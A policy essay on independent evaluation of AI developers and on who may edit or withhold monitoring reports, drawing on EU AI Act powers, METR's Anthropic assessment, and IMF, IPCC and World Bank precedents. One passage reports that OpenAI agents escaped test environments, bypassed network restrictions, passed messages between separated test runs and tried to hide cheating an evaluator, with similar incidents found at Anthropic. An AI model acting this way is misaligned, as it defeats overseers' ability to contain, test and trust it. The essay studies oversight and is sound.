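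The European Union has gone further by giving the European Commission the power, since 2 August 2026, to enforce the parts of its AI Act that cover general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents and, if these don't settle the matter, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). Developers that signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must also give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, but Meta declined to sign.

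These powers may not cover the work that matters most. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, the Commission asked both how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations as soon as December. But some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, The Next Web reported in October. An international monitor with similar powers would have the same problem, because it would care most about training runs, which finish before anything goes on sale. The Act's evaluation clause also provides for access to a model but doesn't mention entering a data centre.

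### The terms in late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI made the same commitment. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had started on these terms, with company equipment and desks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the METR staff can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

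| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | UK AI Security Institute | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Agreement with the company | Agreements with the company | Voluntary arrangements | AI Act |
| What they can see | Most internal tools and systems | Whatever each agreed scope covers | Models that companies choose to share | Documents and the model, including source code |
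| Company's power over the report | No veto, but can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and ask for a delay | Depends on the arrangement | Can claim protection for trade secrets |
| Cost of refusing access | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | A large fine |

The ban on vetoes protects METR's conclusions, but a redaction clause that covers the evidence can have much the same effect as a veto. Suppose the developer in the invented case had an embedded evaluator with immediate access to the training logs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information as examples of what is commercially sensitive. A developer that took the same view could redact the number of chips, the 35 days and the estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The evaluator could still write that the developer had exceeded the limit, but couldn't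 defend the statement when the home state disputed it.

OpenAI can only request a delay, so an assessor can refuse. Whether an assessor will refuse depends partly on how much it wants its agreement renewed. If a developer replaces its models every three months, a report that comes out three months late describes a model that is no longer in use. The agreed scope of an assessment could matter even more than delays, because the assessor never sees awkward material outside that scope and OpenAI has no need to redact it.

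Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, get less access than METR and narrower rights to publish. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially, yet it is paying Accenture, as Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic's announcement also says that pooled or government funding would be better, and acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

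Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but bank supervisors have more power because they can legally order a bank to change what it does. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has there. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, accept that today's evaluators can look and warn but can't stop anything. However, they note that bank supervision also began by agreement and only later became binding in law, and they think voluntary steps should be followed by contracts and then laws.

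### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the fullest test so far of what an invited evaluator will publish. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests, but it gave them more than they had expected, including test scores for unreleased models.

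Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do.

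Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the increase, which would mean that Anthropic would have sped up to about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

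METR also reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, the central estimate of the speedup was just below two. Anthropic's staff thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that it was plausible they had passed two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

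The public wording was accurate but not candid in the sense used here, because a reader could easily have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean a factor of 1.3, which would have sounded much less urgent than what the staff believed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

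METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It didn't endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

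Anthropic's reason is serious, since a rival could use a description of what makes its research faster. But the public could use the same facts to see how quickly AI is taking over AI research. In a pilot earlier in 2026, METR studied the risk that AI agents would act against the companies using them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could all decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, these restrictions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Redaction seems to do the most harm where safety evidence is also a trade secret, and that overlap is likely to grow as AI does more of the research.

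In its October announcement, Anthropic promised METR's embedded staff that redactions would be narrow, but in this assessment it could redact any non-public information. The assessment began two months before the announcement, so it may have followed older terms. If the next report under the October terms has as many gaps, the promise will have made little practical difference.

### How much an invited evaluator's candor proves

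METR did publish findings that were unwelcome to its host, Anthropic, which it had already criticized once that year. In May, METR (2026) wrote of the company's February risk report that "we do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", and objected, among other things, to the small sample in a staff survey. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR the widest access it had yet had. Developers have some incentive not to invite back an evaluator who offends them, but in this case Anthropic invited METR back.

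The November assessment was a fairly easy test, though. Amodei had warned in September that AI was increasingly building AI, and had called for the industry to slow down. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors would be glad to hear that its models were improving at twice the old pace. The review of the August report was less welcome, because METR questioned the company's wording and thought its July models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. But METR agreed that the risk from those models was low. Nobody yet knows how a developer would treat an evaluator who found that a profitable model was unsafe, or that the company had broken the law.

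The case also doesn't cover companies that invite no outside evaluators. Developers who expect a bad report have the most reason not to invite them, so published assessments probably make the industry look better than it is.

Friendship may soften an evaluator's judgement as much as fear does. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would have to step aside. METR deserves credit for publishing this, and its criticism of Anthropic suggests that the ties haven't silenced it. But because the evidence is redacted, outsiders can't check whether a more detached evaluator would have written 2.5 instead of 2.

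A stranger could not fully replace METR's judgement either, because the science is young. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of "auditing" and "verifying". Accountants can audit a company because they share rules about what its accounts should contain. But nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, so an evaluator's verdict today is mostly expert opinion. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence itself so that a wider group can argue about it and develop standards. An evaluator can be sincere and still be wrong, as most of the IMF's economists were about banks before 2008, and redaction hides evidence from outsiders who might notice the mistake.

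### When a government controls the access

Governments can also cut off outside evaluators' access to a model. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce issued an export-control directive that compelled Anthropic to disable two models it had launched that month, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. The suspension lasted 18 days. Tucker and colleagues object that officials imposed and lifted it at their own discretion, without a process laid down in law. An outside evaluator testing either model would presumably have had to stop when customers lost access.

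Export controls could also let Washington decide who evaluates frontier models. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. If those rules covered the inner workings of frontier models, a Brazilian inspector would need an American licence to read a training log in San Francisco, while an American colleague would not. Iran had to exclude IAEA inspectors openly, so Grossi could protest, but it would be harder to protest if the United States simply never issued a licence.

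By early May, the White House had already opposed Anthropic's plan to let more organisations use Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weak points in computer security, according to Insurance Journal (2026). There was a sensible case for caution, since the same skill helps attackers. But outside evaluators would need to examine models like this, and a government that wanted to keep evaluators out would cite security as the reason.

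The same difficulty arises for findings in the dispute over cryptography. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. They announced no pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure without slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

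Publishing a working attack would be reckless, so some secrecy is justified. But the agency breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, so it has an interest in others leaving flaws unrepaired. Foreign governments whose banks use the same encryption must rely on the companies and Washington to tell them how serious the weaknesses are. An international monitor could help by reading the findings in confidence and telling its members how urgently to act. It would need a treaty right to do so, because a company's promise of access can't override an order from its own government.

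### Developers' evidence at second hand

A monitoring body that never enters a laboratory still depends on what laboratories release. The UN's AI Panel warned in its preliminary report that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel's own claims about what AI can do nevertheless rest heavily on material from developers or organisations close to them, such as benchmark scores and estimates of how quickly the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling. They object that the Panel didn't explain how it corrected for this.

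The Panel had little choice of evidence, since it may only synthesise existing work. Some of the material is also more reliable than its source suggests, because outsiders can rerun a public benchmark on a released model. But without extra funding or anyone's permission, the Panel could have marked which claims an independent team had checked and which came only from the company concerned.

Its September brief on OpenAI's escaped agents had the same weakness. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the agents bypassed network restrictions, passed messages between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand what it meant until after an audit in July. METR has also published a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour. Still, the inquiries could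 begin only because someone had investigated and disclosed the findings. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three similar incidents, and later a fourth.

If a developer never searches its transcripts, or searches them and doesn't disclose what it finds, the Panel has no incident to write about. A developer that does disclose an incident exposes itself to a critical UN brief. The IMF economist faced a similar incentive to stay silent, because only giving a warning put her career at risk. A monitor that relies on voluntary disclosure will therefore be hardest on the companies that disclose the most, unless it can also examine those that don't.

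### Making access less of a favor

Evaluators could publish developers' refusals without waiting for a law. METR may already disclose redactions. It could also list each request that a developer declined, with the date and reason, much as the IAEA lists the sites that Iran keeps closed. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest letting a company withhold the content of a decision record for a stated reason and period, as long as it discloses that the record exists. That rule would also suit evaluations. An expiry date would help with trade secrets, because a method that gives a company an advantage now may be common knowledge within a year or two.

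A list of refusals would miss requests that an evaluator never made. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try Anthropic's unreleased models during the autumn assessment. It may not have needed them, but an evaluator may also decide not to ask because it expects a refusal. A monitor could remove this doubt by sending every developer the same list of requests and publishing the answers side by side. Readers could then compare OpenAI, Anthropic and any company that did not answer.

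Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to reward lenient evaluators with better terms. The contract should run for a fixed period and require public reasons for ending it early. It should list what the company may redact, set a deadline for redactions, and send disputes to someone neither side employs. Companies have a legitimate interest in strict security clauses. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But companies can refuse to sign a standard contract, and a company under no pressure will hold out for softer terms.

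Random selection prevents a developer from choosing whom an evaluator interviews. Suppose that a fifth of a developer's researchers think a safety test was inadequate. If the company suggests 15 people for interview, it could easily choose 15 who are satisfied. If the evaluator draws 15 names at random from the staff list, the chance of missing all the doubters is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%. But random sampling usually misses rare events. If each of Anthropic's four incidents had left one transcript among the 141,000, an evaluator would have to read about 62,000 transcripts for a 90% chance of finding even one of the four, according to the sampling formula that nuclear inspectors use. Evaluators looking for rare incidents need to search the whole archive themselves, which requires much deeper access than a sample.

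Using several evaluators at one firm would make it less risky for each to criticise the firm, because a company that dropped one critic would still face the others. It also lets readers compare the evaluators' conclusions, provided they examine the same thing. OpenAI's four assessors each have an agreed scope, and if those scopes don't overlap, readers will get only one opinion on each subject. A company that picks all its evaluators can also favour the most lenient. The levy-funded administrator that Kalkar and colleagues propose would prevent this by assigning the evaluators.

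Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out of an evaluator's scope. They need legal protection more than evaluators do, since they risk their jobs and sometimes their shares. In 2024 OpenAI released former employees from agreements that could have cost them their equity for criticizing the company. Since January 2026, California has protected certain staff of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers. But the law covers reports to American authorities and company managers, so an engineer who gave the logs in the invented case to an international monitor might be breaking a confidentiality agreement. A treaty could require its members to protect reports made to the monitor as well.

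All these measures work better when backed by a legal right of entry, because a developer that keeps evaluators out to avoid an unwelcome report then risks a fine. But a right of entry doesn't guarantee candor. The Commission belongs to a union that trades heavily with the United States, and President Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies. The Commission could therefore hesitate to use its powers against an American developer. METR has no such powers, but it also has no trade to protect, so it was freer to say what it thought of Anthropic than a cautious regulator might be. METR also gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. An AI monitor could divide the work in a similar way, with governments guaranteeing entry by treaty and independent evaluators writing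 the findings, as long as no government or developer could choose which evaluators went in.

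## Who may change or hold back a report

A frank finding from inside a laboratory or finance ministry helps other people only once they can read it, and somebody usually has the right to edit, delay or withhold it first. Monitoring bodies have given these rights to very different people.

| Report | Who settles the wording | Who can delay it | Who can refuse to publish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF country report | Staff, though the country can have a few kinds of detail deleted | The country, for up to 28 days | The country |
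| IPCC summary for policymakers | Governments and authors, by consensus | In practice, any government | In practice, any government |
| IPCC full report | The authors | Governments, which accept it as a whole | Governments, though none can edit it |
| IAEA report to its Board | The director general | The director general | The Board, by keeping it restricted |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair | The chair | No government has a stated right to |
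| UN AI Panel report | The Panel's members | The members, within the UN's calendar | The members |

### Refusal and deletion at the IMF

An IMF member can refuse to let the IMF publish the staff's report on its economy, but silence counts as consent. Under the *2026 Guidance Note on the Fund's Transparency Policy*, staff publish the report unless the government objects or asks for more time before the Executive Board finishes discussing it. The government can take 14 more days, and then another 14, after which silence again counts as consent. If it refuses, the IMF keeps a notice of the refusal on its website until the report comes out. Governments can opt out of the silence rule, but the IMF also posts a notice if they miss the deadline.

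Countries that borrow from the IMF have less freedom to refuse publication, because the managing director will generally not recommend a loan unless the borrower agrees to publish the staff report that goes with it. The United States and China don't borrow from the IMF, so the members with the most power over it are also among the freest to refuse publication.

A government that agrees to publication can ask for deletions on only two main grounds. It can ask to remove facts that are not yet known in the markets and are specific enough to set off a disruptive reaction soon, and operational details of a policy that would fail if they came out early. It could ask to delete a planned date for a devaluation, but not the staff's view that American debt is a growing risk to global stability. Under the guidance, staff should not delete material merely because it is politically sensitive. The Board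 receives the full text and a memorandum showing every deletion.

Before the 2008 crisis, one IMF economist described closing meetings with governments as negotiations over language. The current rules forbid such negotiation. Staff must discuss all their main points with the government so that nothing surprises it. They may not show it a draft of their advice, but they do show it the passages that describe its views. A government that disagrees can publish a reply alongside the report.

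The IMF's *Key Trends in Implementing the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2026) covers reports that the Board considered in 2023. Governments allowed the IMF to publish 98% of the main staff reports. Advanced economies allowed all of theirs, after an average of six days, compared with 16 for other countries. Only 15 of 207 published reports had deletions other than those the rules require for certain debt ratings. These were 2 of 39 reports on advanced economies and 13 of 168 on other countries. (The IMF's summary says 15%, but the regional numbers in its table add up only if they are counts.) Deletion therefore seems rare and fairly evenhanded.

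Corrections are far more common. Staff handled about 2,000 requests in 2023 and approved 83% of them. They corrected 97% of the reports on advanced economies and a much smaller share of the others. In a survey for the IMF's *Transparency Policy Review* (2013), Executive Directors and national officials had already complained of unequal treatment, and several pointed to the high rate of changes in reports on advanced countries. Rich countries may just have more officials to check each table. But the rules also let staff correct "evident ambiguity", which a well-staffed treasury could use to press for milder wording. The rules forbid corrections that change a sentence's intended meaning, and the Board sees every correction. The public sees only the totals, and those for 2023 were not published until May 2026.

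These rules also apply only once managers have cleared the report for the Board. They don't limit what managers and other departments do to a draft before that, and the former IMF official Martin Mühleisen thinks criticism of large economies gets diluted at that stage.

The IAEA's director general writes its reports on individual states, and the Board can't edit them. The Board can keep them restricted, but diplomats usually leak important ones to journalists within hours. The director general has more power than the Board to withhold information. In September 2009 France's foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, said that Mohamed ElBaradei, then director general, had left the agency's evidence of Iranian weapons research out of his latest report. The agency called the charge baseless. ElBaradei had a respectable reason for caution, because he doubted that the Western documents were authentic.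 Governments learned how much evidence the agency held only after Yukiya Amano replaced him.

### A climate summary in Berlin

The IPCC's scientists write a long report and a short summary for policymakers. Governments approve the summary line by line with the scientists present, and the scientists can reject wording that their chapters don't support. Governments accept the long report as a whole and can't rewrite it. If they fail to agree on the summary, the rules allow them to record their differences, but in practice delegates keep talking until nobody objects, so one determined government can get a sentence removed.

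In April 2014, delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin to approve an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) summary on how to limit climate change, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). The draft sorted countries into four income groups and showed each group's emissions. The Third Pole reported that developing countries feared such charts would help rich countries reopen the question of who should bear the cost. According to Third World Resurgence, Saudi Arabia called the groupings "unacceptable" and said the IPCC normally sorted countries by region or into developed and developing.

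The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, compared the approved summary with a leaked draft. Governments had deleted or changed several paragraphs and figures, and the income groups were among the most conspicuous cuts. *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (Howard, 2014) reported that one deleted chart, which researchers later published in *Science*, showed that much of the recent growth in emissions came from Asia. *The New York Times* reported that rich countries, including the United States, also struck out language that might have implied large payments to poorer countries.

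Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote in an open letter that delegates removed almost three-quarters of the text in his part of the summary, sometimes because only one or two countries objected. He suggested renaming the document the summary *by* policymakers. Navroz Dubash and two co-authors, who had also worked on the report, were less critical. They argued in *Science* that deciding how to group countries is partly a political choice, so the delegates were not simply censoring facts.

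Governments don't always succeed in blocking a passage they oppose. *Changing climate change*, drawing on interviews and meeting reports, recounts that in September 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a passage about the "carbon budget", the total carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level. It was the last part of that summary to gain approval. The summary's authors had heard rumours of resistance and had carefully prepared the evidence for each sentence. The carbon budget was a physical result, whereas the charts in Berlin compared groups of countries and so suggested who was to blame. A finding about a named AI developer would be even harder to get approved.

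Some interventions also improve the text. An expert quoted in the Associated Press article *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014) called many of them "incredibly helpful" for clarity, but said that governments had a "one-way valve" and could only take things out. Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts with approved summaries from the same round of reports and found that approval tended to make the text longer. Both can be true, since delegates can add qualifications while they remove claims.

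Authors may soften a report before the delegates arrive. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws on the experience of a lead author of an IPCC health chapter, suggests that authors may avoid clear statements after several rounds of critical comments. Outsiders can see what governments deleted in Berlin, because the chapters survived and somebody leaked the draft, but they can't see what authors left out because it wasn't worth the trouble.

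Defenders of the process answer that governments which have approved every line can't later dismiss the result, but approval didn't bind governments that way in the clearest test, in 2018. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* describes approval as a way to secure governments' buy-in and their acceptance of the reports as definitive. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, though the United States said that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. In December, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and wanted only to "note" it. Approval had still achieved something, since the four countries argued about the verb rather than the science.

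The quarrels also recurred when governments approved the next mitigation summary in 2022. The United States and Germany objected to the terms "developed" and "developing" countries, according to *IPCC* (Bose, 2022), a report for the campaigning group Third World Network. Bomzan (2022), writing for the same group, reported that delegates were still arguing about climate finance at the very end. Tony Oweke, the former UN negotiator, notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political.

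### The end of *Doing Business*

*Doing Business* was the World Bank's annual ranking of countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. No government could edit the report, but people inside the Bank changed it in 2017.

A draft of the 2018 edition of the World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked China 85th, down from 78th the year before. Chinese officials had complained to the Bank about the country's ranking. Meanwhile, the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, were asking member governments for new capital, and China was expected to play an important part. Kim's aides asked the *Doing Business* team whether a different method would raise China's score. Georgieva and an adviser, Simeon Djankov, who had helped create the ranking, then pressed for changes to China's data. The team altered the figures on starting a business, obtaining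 credit and paying taxes. When the Bank published the report on 31 October 2017, China ranked 78th again. Members agreed on the capital increase the following April.

This account comes from the American law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank hired after staff reported irregularities in 2020. The lawyers searched the Bank's records and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. They described Georgieva as directly involved but had weaker evidence about Kim, writing that his aides had acted "presumably" at his direction. Members of the team told the lawyers that they had feared retaliation if they objected. The lawyers also found that staff had altered data in the 2020 edition in Saudi Arabia's favour.

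Georgieva, by then head of the IMF, said she disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her role and had only asked staff to check that the figures were right. Shanta Devarajan, who had supervised the ranking, said publicly that Georgieva had never pressed him to change the data and that the lawyers had quoted him selectively. The dispute is about what Georgieva intended, and the Bank's own review had already concluded in December 2020 that China's correct place in the 2018 edition was 85th.

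The Bank ended *Doing Business* on 16 September 2021, the day it released the lawyers' findings. Its successor, *Business Ready*, first appeared in October 2024, and the Bank now publishes the detailed data so that outsiders can recalculate the scores, which they could not do in 2017. An AI monitor that condensed its findings into a grade for each developer would face the same kind of pressure, because a small change in one input can move a grade without anyone having to defend a false statement. It could protect itself by publishing any inputs that aren't secret.

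### The two expert reports on AI

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition of the International AI Safety Report. The chair has the final say on content and wording. Experts nominated by governments comment on drafts, see a nearly final version, and can have any remaining disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix. No government can therefore remove a sentence, although much depends on the chair. The British government appointed the first chair, ran the secretariat and owned the copyright.

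The findings of the UN's AI Panel need no outside approval. Its co-chairs explained its procedure to the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Seven working groups wrote the preliminary report, and every member could read every group's drafts. Each member then read the whole text and decided whether to sign off on it. Yoshua Bengio said that no member could veto the majority's view. A member who refused to sign off could have had the disagreement stated at the end of the report, he said, but nobody did.

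Maria Ressa said in a briefing that forty scientists who must agree "build toward the center", so governments should read the report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This useful caveat is missing from the report, where the panel says only that the text represents a "broad consensus" and that no member is expected to endorse every point.

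Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel smoothed over disagreement, despite its mandate to document disagreement as well as consensus. They want it to state what counts as consensus, explain minority positions and publish records of its deliberations. The Panel had an excuse, since its members took office in February and had to publish by July. But the single sign-off at the end probably discouraged dissent too. A member who doubted one paragraph had to decide whether to stand apart from the whole report in front of 39 new colleagues. A footnote next to the disputed sentence would have made it much easier to dissent.

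Governments had no right to edit the report, but at the June meeting they told the co-chairs what they wanted. India asked for equal attention to AI's opportunities and strict adherence to the mandate. Russia expected a politically neutral text. South Korea asked to see the report before governments met to discuss it, and France urged the Panel not to be afraid to sound the alarm. These requests were fairly harmless because they were made in public. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* records that the Panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". That requirement may matter more, because a government that dislikes a finding can always object that it is a policy recommendation.

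### The Oxford footnote proposal

Before governments settled the Panel's design, Morse and colleagues, most of them working with an Oxford University programme on AI governance, proposed a compromise between the IPCC's line-by-line approval and no approval at all. Independent experts would write the annual report, include every credible position, and send it to a council of 40 states elected by the General Assembly. The experts' text would stand unless a two-thirds majority of the council voted to change it, though any state on the council could add a footnote recording its dissent. The council would try to approve the final report by consensus and, failing that, by two-thirds. The General Assembly didn't adopt this plan.

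Suppose the experts write that a developer "exceeded" a limit on training, as in the invented case, and its home state wants "may have exceeded". If two-thirds means two-thirds of all members, the home state needs 27 votes to change the word. At the IPCC it could refuse to agree until the other delegates gave in. Under this rule it would probably lose the vote and get only a footnote. Readers would see the finding, the objection and the name of the government that objected, which is more than they learn from most international reports.

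The proposal is much weaker at the next step, because approving the whole report also takes 27 votes, so 14 states can block it. A powerful government that couldn't find 26 allies to change a word might well find 13 to withhold approval until the experts changed it themselves. States that abstained to avoid taking sides would help that government, because an abstention would have the same effect as a vote against publication. When the OPCW's members removed José Bustani, 43 governments abstained. A reverse majority would fix this problem, since the report would stand unless 27 states voted to reject it.

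Morse and colleagues propose another safeguard, which may matter more than the vote. Each working group would publish a preliminary version of its report as soon as the group approved it, before the council saw the annual report. If a working group had already published "exceeded", readers would notice a change to "may have exceeded" in the annual report.

Twenty-seven states on the Oxford council could overrule the experts outright, whereas IPCC authors can reject wording that their evidence doesn't support. States could also add so many footnotes that settled findings looked doubtful. When a government wants to add its view on a subject that an IMF staff report left out, the IMF allows it roughly 30 to 40 extra words. A similar limit, and a requirement to give a reason, would let a government object to a finding without obscuring it.

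### The trusted adviser and the public critic

The IMF's guidance describes the Fund as both a "trusted advisor" and a "global economic watchdog". An advisor promises discretion, so officials admit problems that they would never mention to a watchdog, which would warn the people those problems could harm. Many disputes about candor are about how much of one role a monitor should give up for the other.

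Thailand before its 1997 currency crisis is the standard example. IMF officials grew alarmed in 1996 about the country's foreign borrowing and fixed exchange rate. Stanley Fischer, then the IMF's second most senior official, later said they had warned the Thai government repeatedly but couldn't overcome the government's sense of denial. Yet the IMF's 1997 annual report recorded that its directors had "strongly praised" Thailand's economic performance. The currency collapsed in July 1997, and the crisis spread across Asia. The IMF had been candid with the Thai government, but investors and neighbouring countries heard only the praise.

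A public warning could have started the panic the IMF feared, perhaps while Thailand still had time to adjust. This is the best argument for discretion, and it is strongest when publicity would itself cause the harm, as with a bank short of cash or a software flaw that attackers could use. It hardly applies to an AI developer that has exceeded a training limit, because publishing the breach would embarrass the company without making the model more dangerous.

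Private frankness also depends on the threat of publication, because a government or company can ignore a monitor that it knows will never go public, as Thailand did. Google's Project Zero, a computer security team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, reports each flaw privately and normally publishes it after 90 days, whether or not the company has fixed it. In 2019 the team reported that companies had met the deadline for about 96% of the flaws, though some would have acted without it. An AI monitor could likewise warn a developer privately about a dangerous weakness and set a publication date that the developer can't move.

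It is harder to tell whether publication makes monitoring staff write blunter or more cautious reports, because nobody can see what the same staff would have written in a confidential report. The IMF tells staff that a government's decision about publication should not affect their candor, but this instruction is not evidence that the decision has no effect.

The closest natural experiment comes from the US Federal Reserve. In October 1993, members of its interest-rate committee learned that the Fed had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed soon agreed to publish them after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software to analyse what members talked about, and found that less experienced members came better prepared and used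 more data but also conformed more. The three researchers judged that the better preparation outweighed the conformity.

The comparison with the Fed is loose, because the Fed published its conversations and a monitor mostly publishes its conclusions. It still weakens the case for one of Tucker and colleagues' requests, that the UN Panel publish records of its deliberations. Those records would show outsiders how the Panel reached its conclusions, but members might save their doubts for unrecorded conversations. The Panel could instead publish the reasons for its decisions and the minority views, without recording who said what in the meetings.

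### Dates, logs, dissents and simultaneous release

A fixed release date makes it harder to bury a report, because people notice if it doesn't appear. On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published weak employment figures on schedule. The schedule didn't protect the bureau's head, Erika McEntarfer, whom President Trump dismissed a few hours later. A timetable also has to set when work on a report starts. The IMF's 28-day limit for publication runs from the Board's discussion, so it didn't apply when the IMF postponed its review of the United States in 2025.

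When a body that works by agreement faces a deadline, the easiest way to finish on time is to leave out whatever its members can't settle. Ressa said the Panel's members had roughly a month to debate the preliminary report. A monitor could instead publish on the fixed date with a list of the questions still in dispute, and settle them in a later update. The UN Panel could do this in its first comprehensive report, due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

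A published log of changes would show who asked for what. The IMF already gives its Board annual reports on all requests for changes, with the reasons for accepting or rejecting them. A public version, perhaps a year later, would let outsiders check whether large members get more softening "corrections" than small ones. It might have deterred the changes to China's data in 2017, or at least put them on record without staff having to risk their careers to reveal them. If the log starts only when the draft reaches the board, managers will avoid it by asking for their changes earlier. An AI monitor should start the log with the inspectors' first complete draft and include developers' redactions.

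The UN Panel makes its assessments available to all member states at the same time. This protects smaller countries, which would otherwise negotiate with better-informed ones, and gives nobody early access that they could use to lobby for changes. Information shared early can also leak. In July 2017 Britain's statistics office stopped showing ministers its figures before publication. Alexander Kurov and colleagues found that the pound had tended to move in the direction the figures implied shortly before they came out, and that this stopped after the change. But simultaneous release conflicts with fairness to an accused developer, which should be able to correct factual errors before publication. The IMF takes a sensible middle course. Its staff tell the country what they will say and let it check its own stated views, but don't show it the draft.

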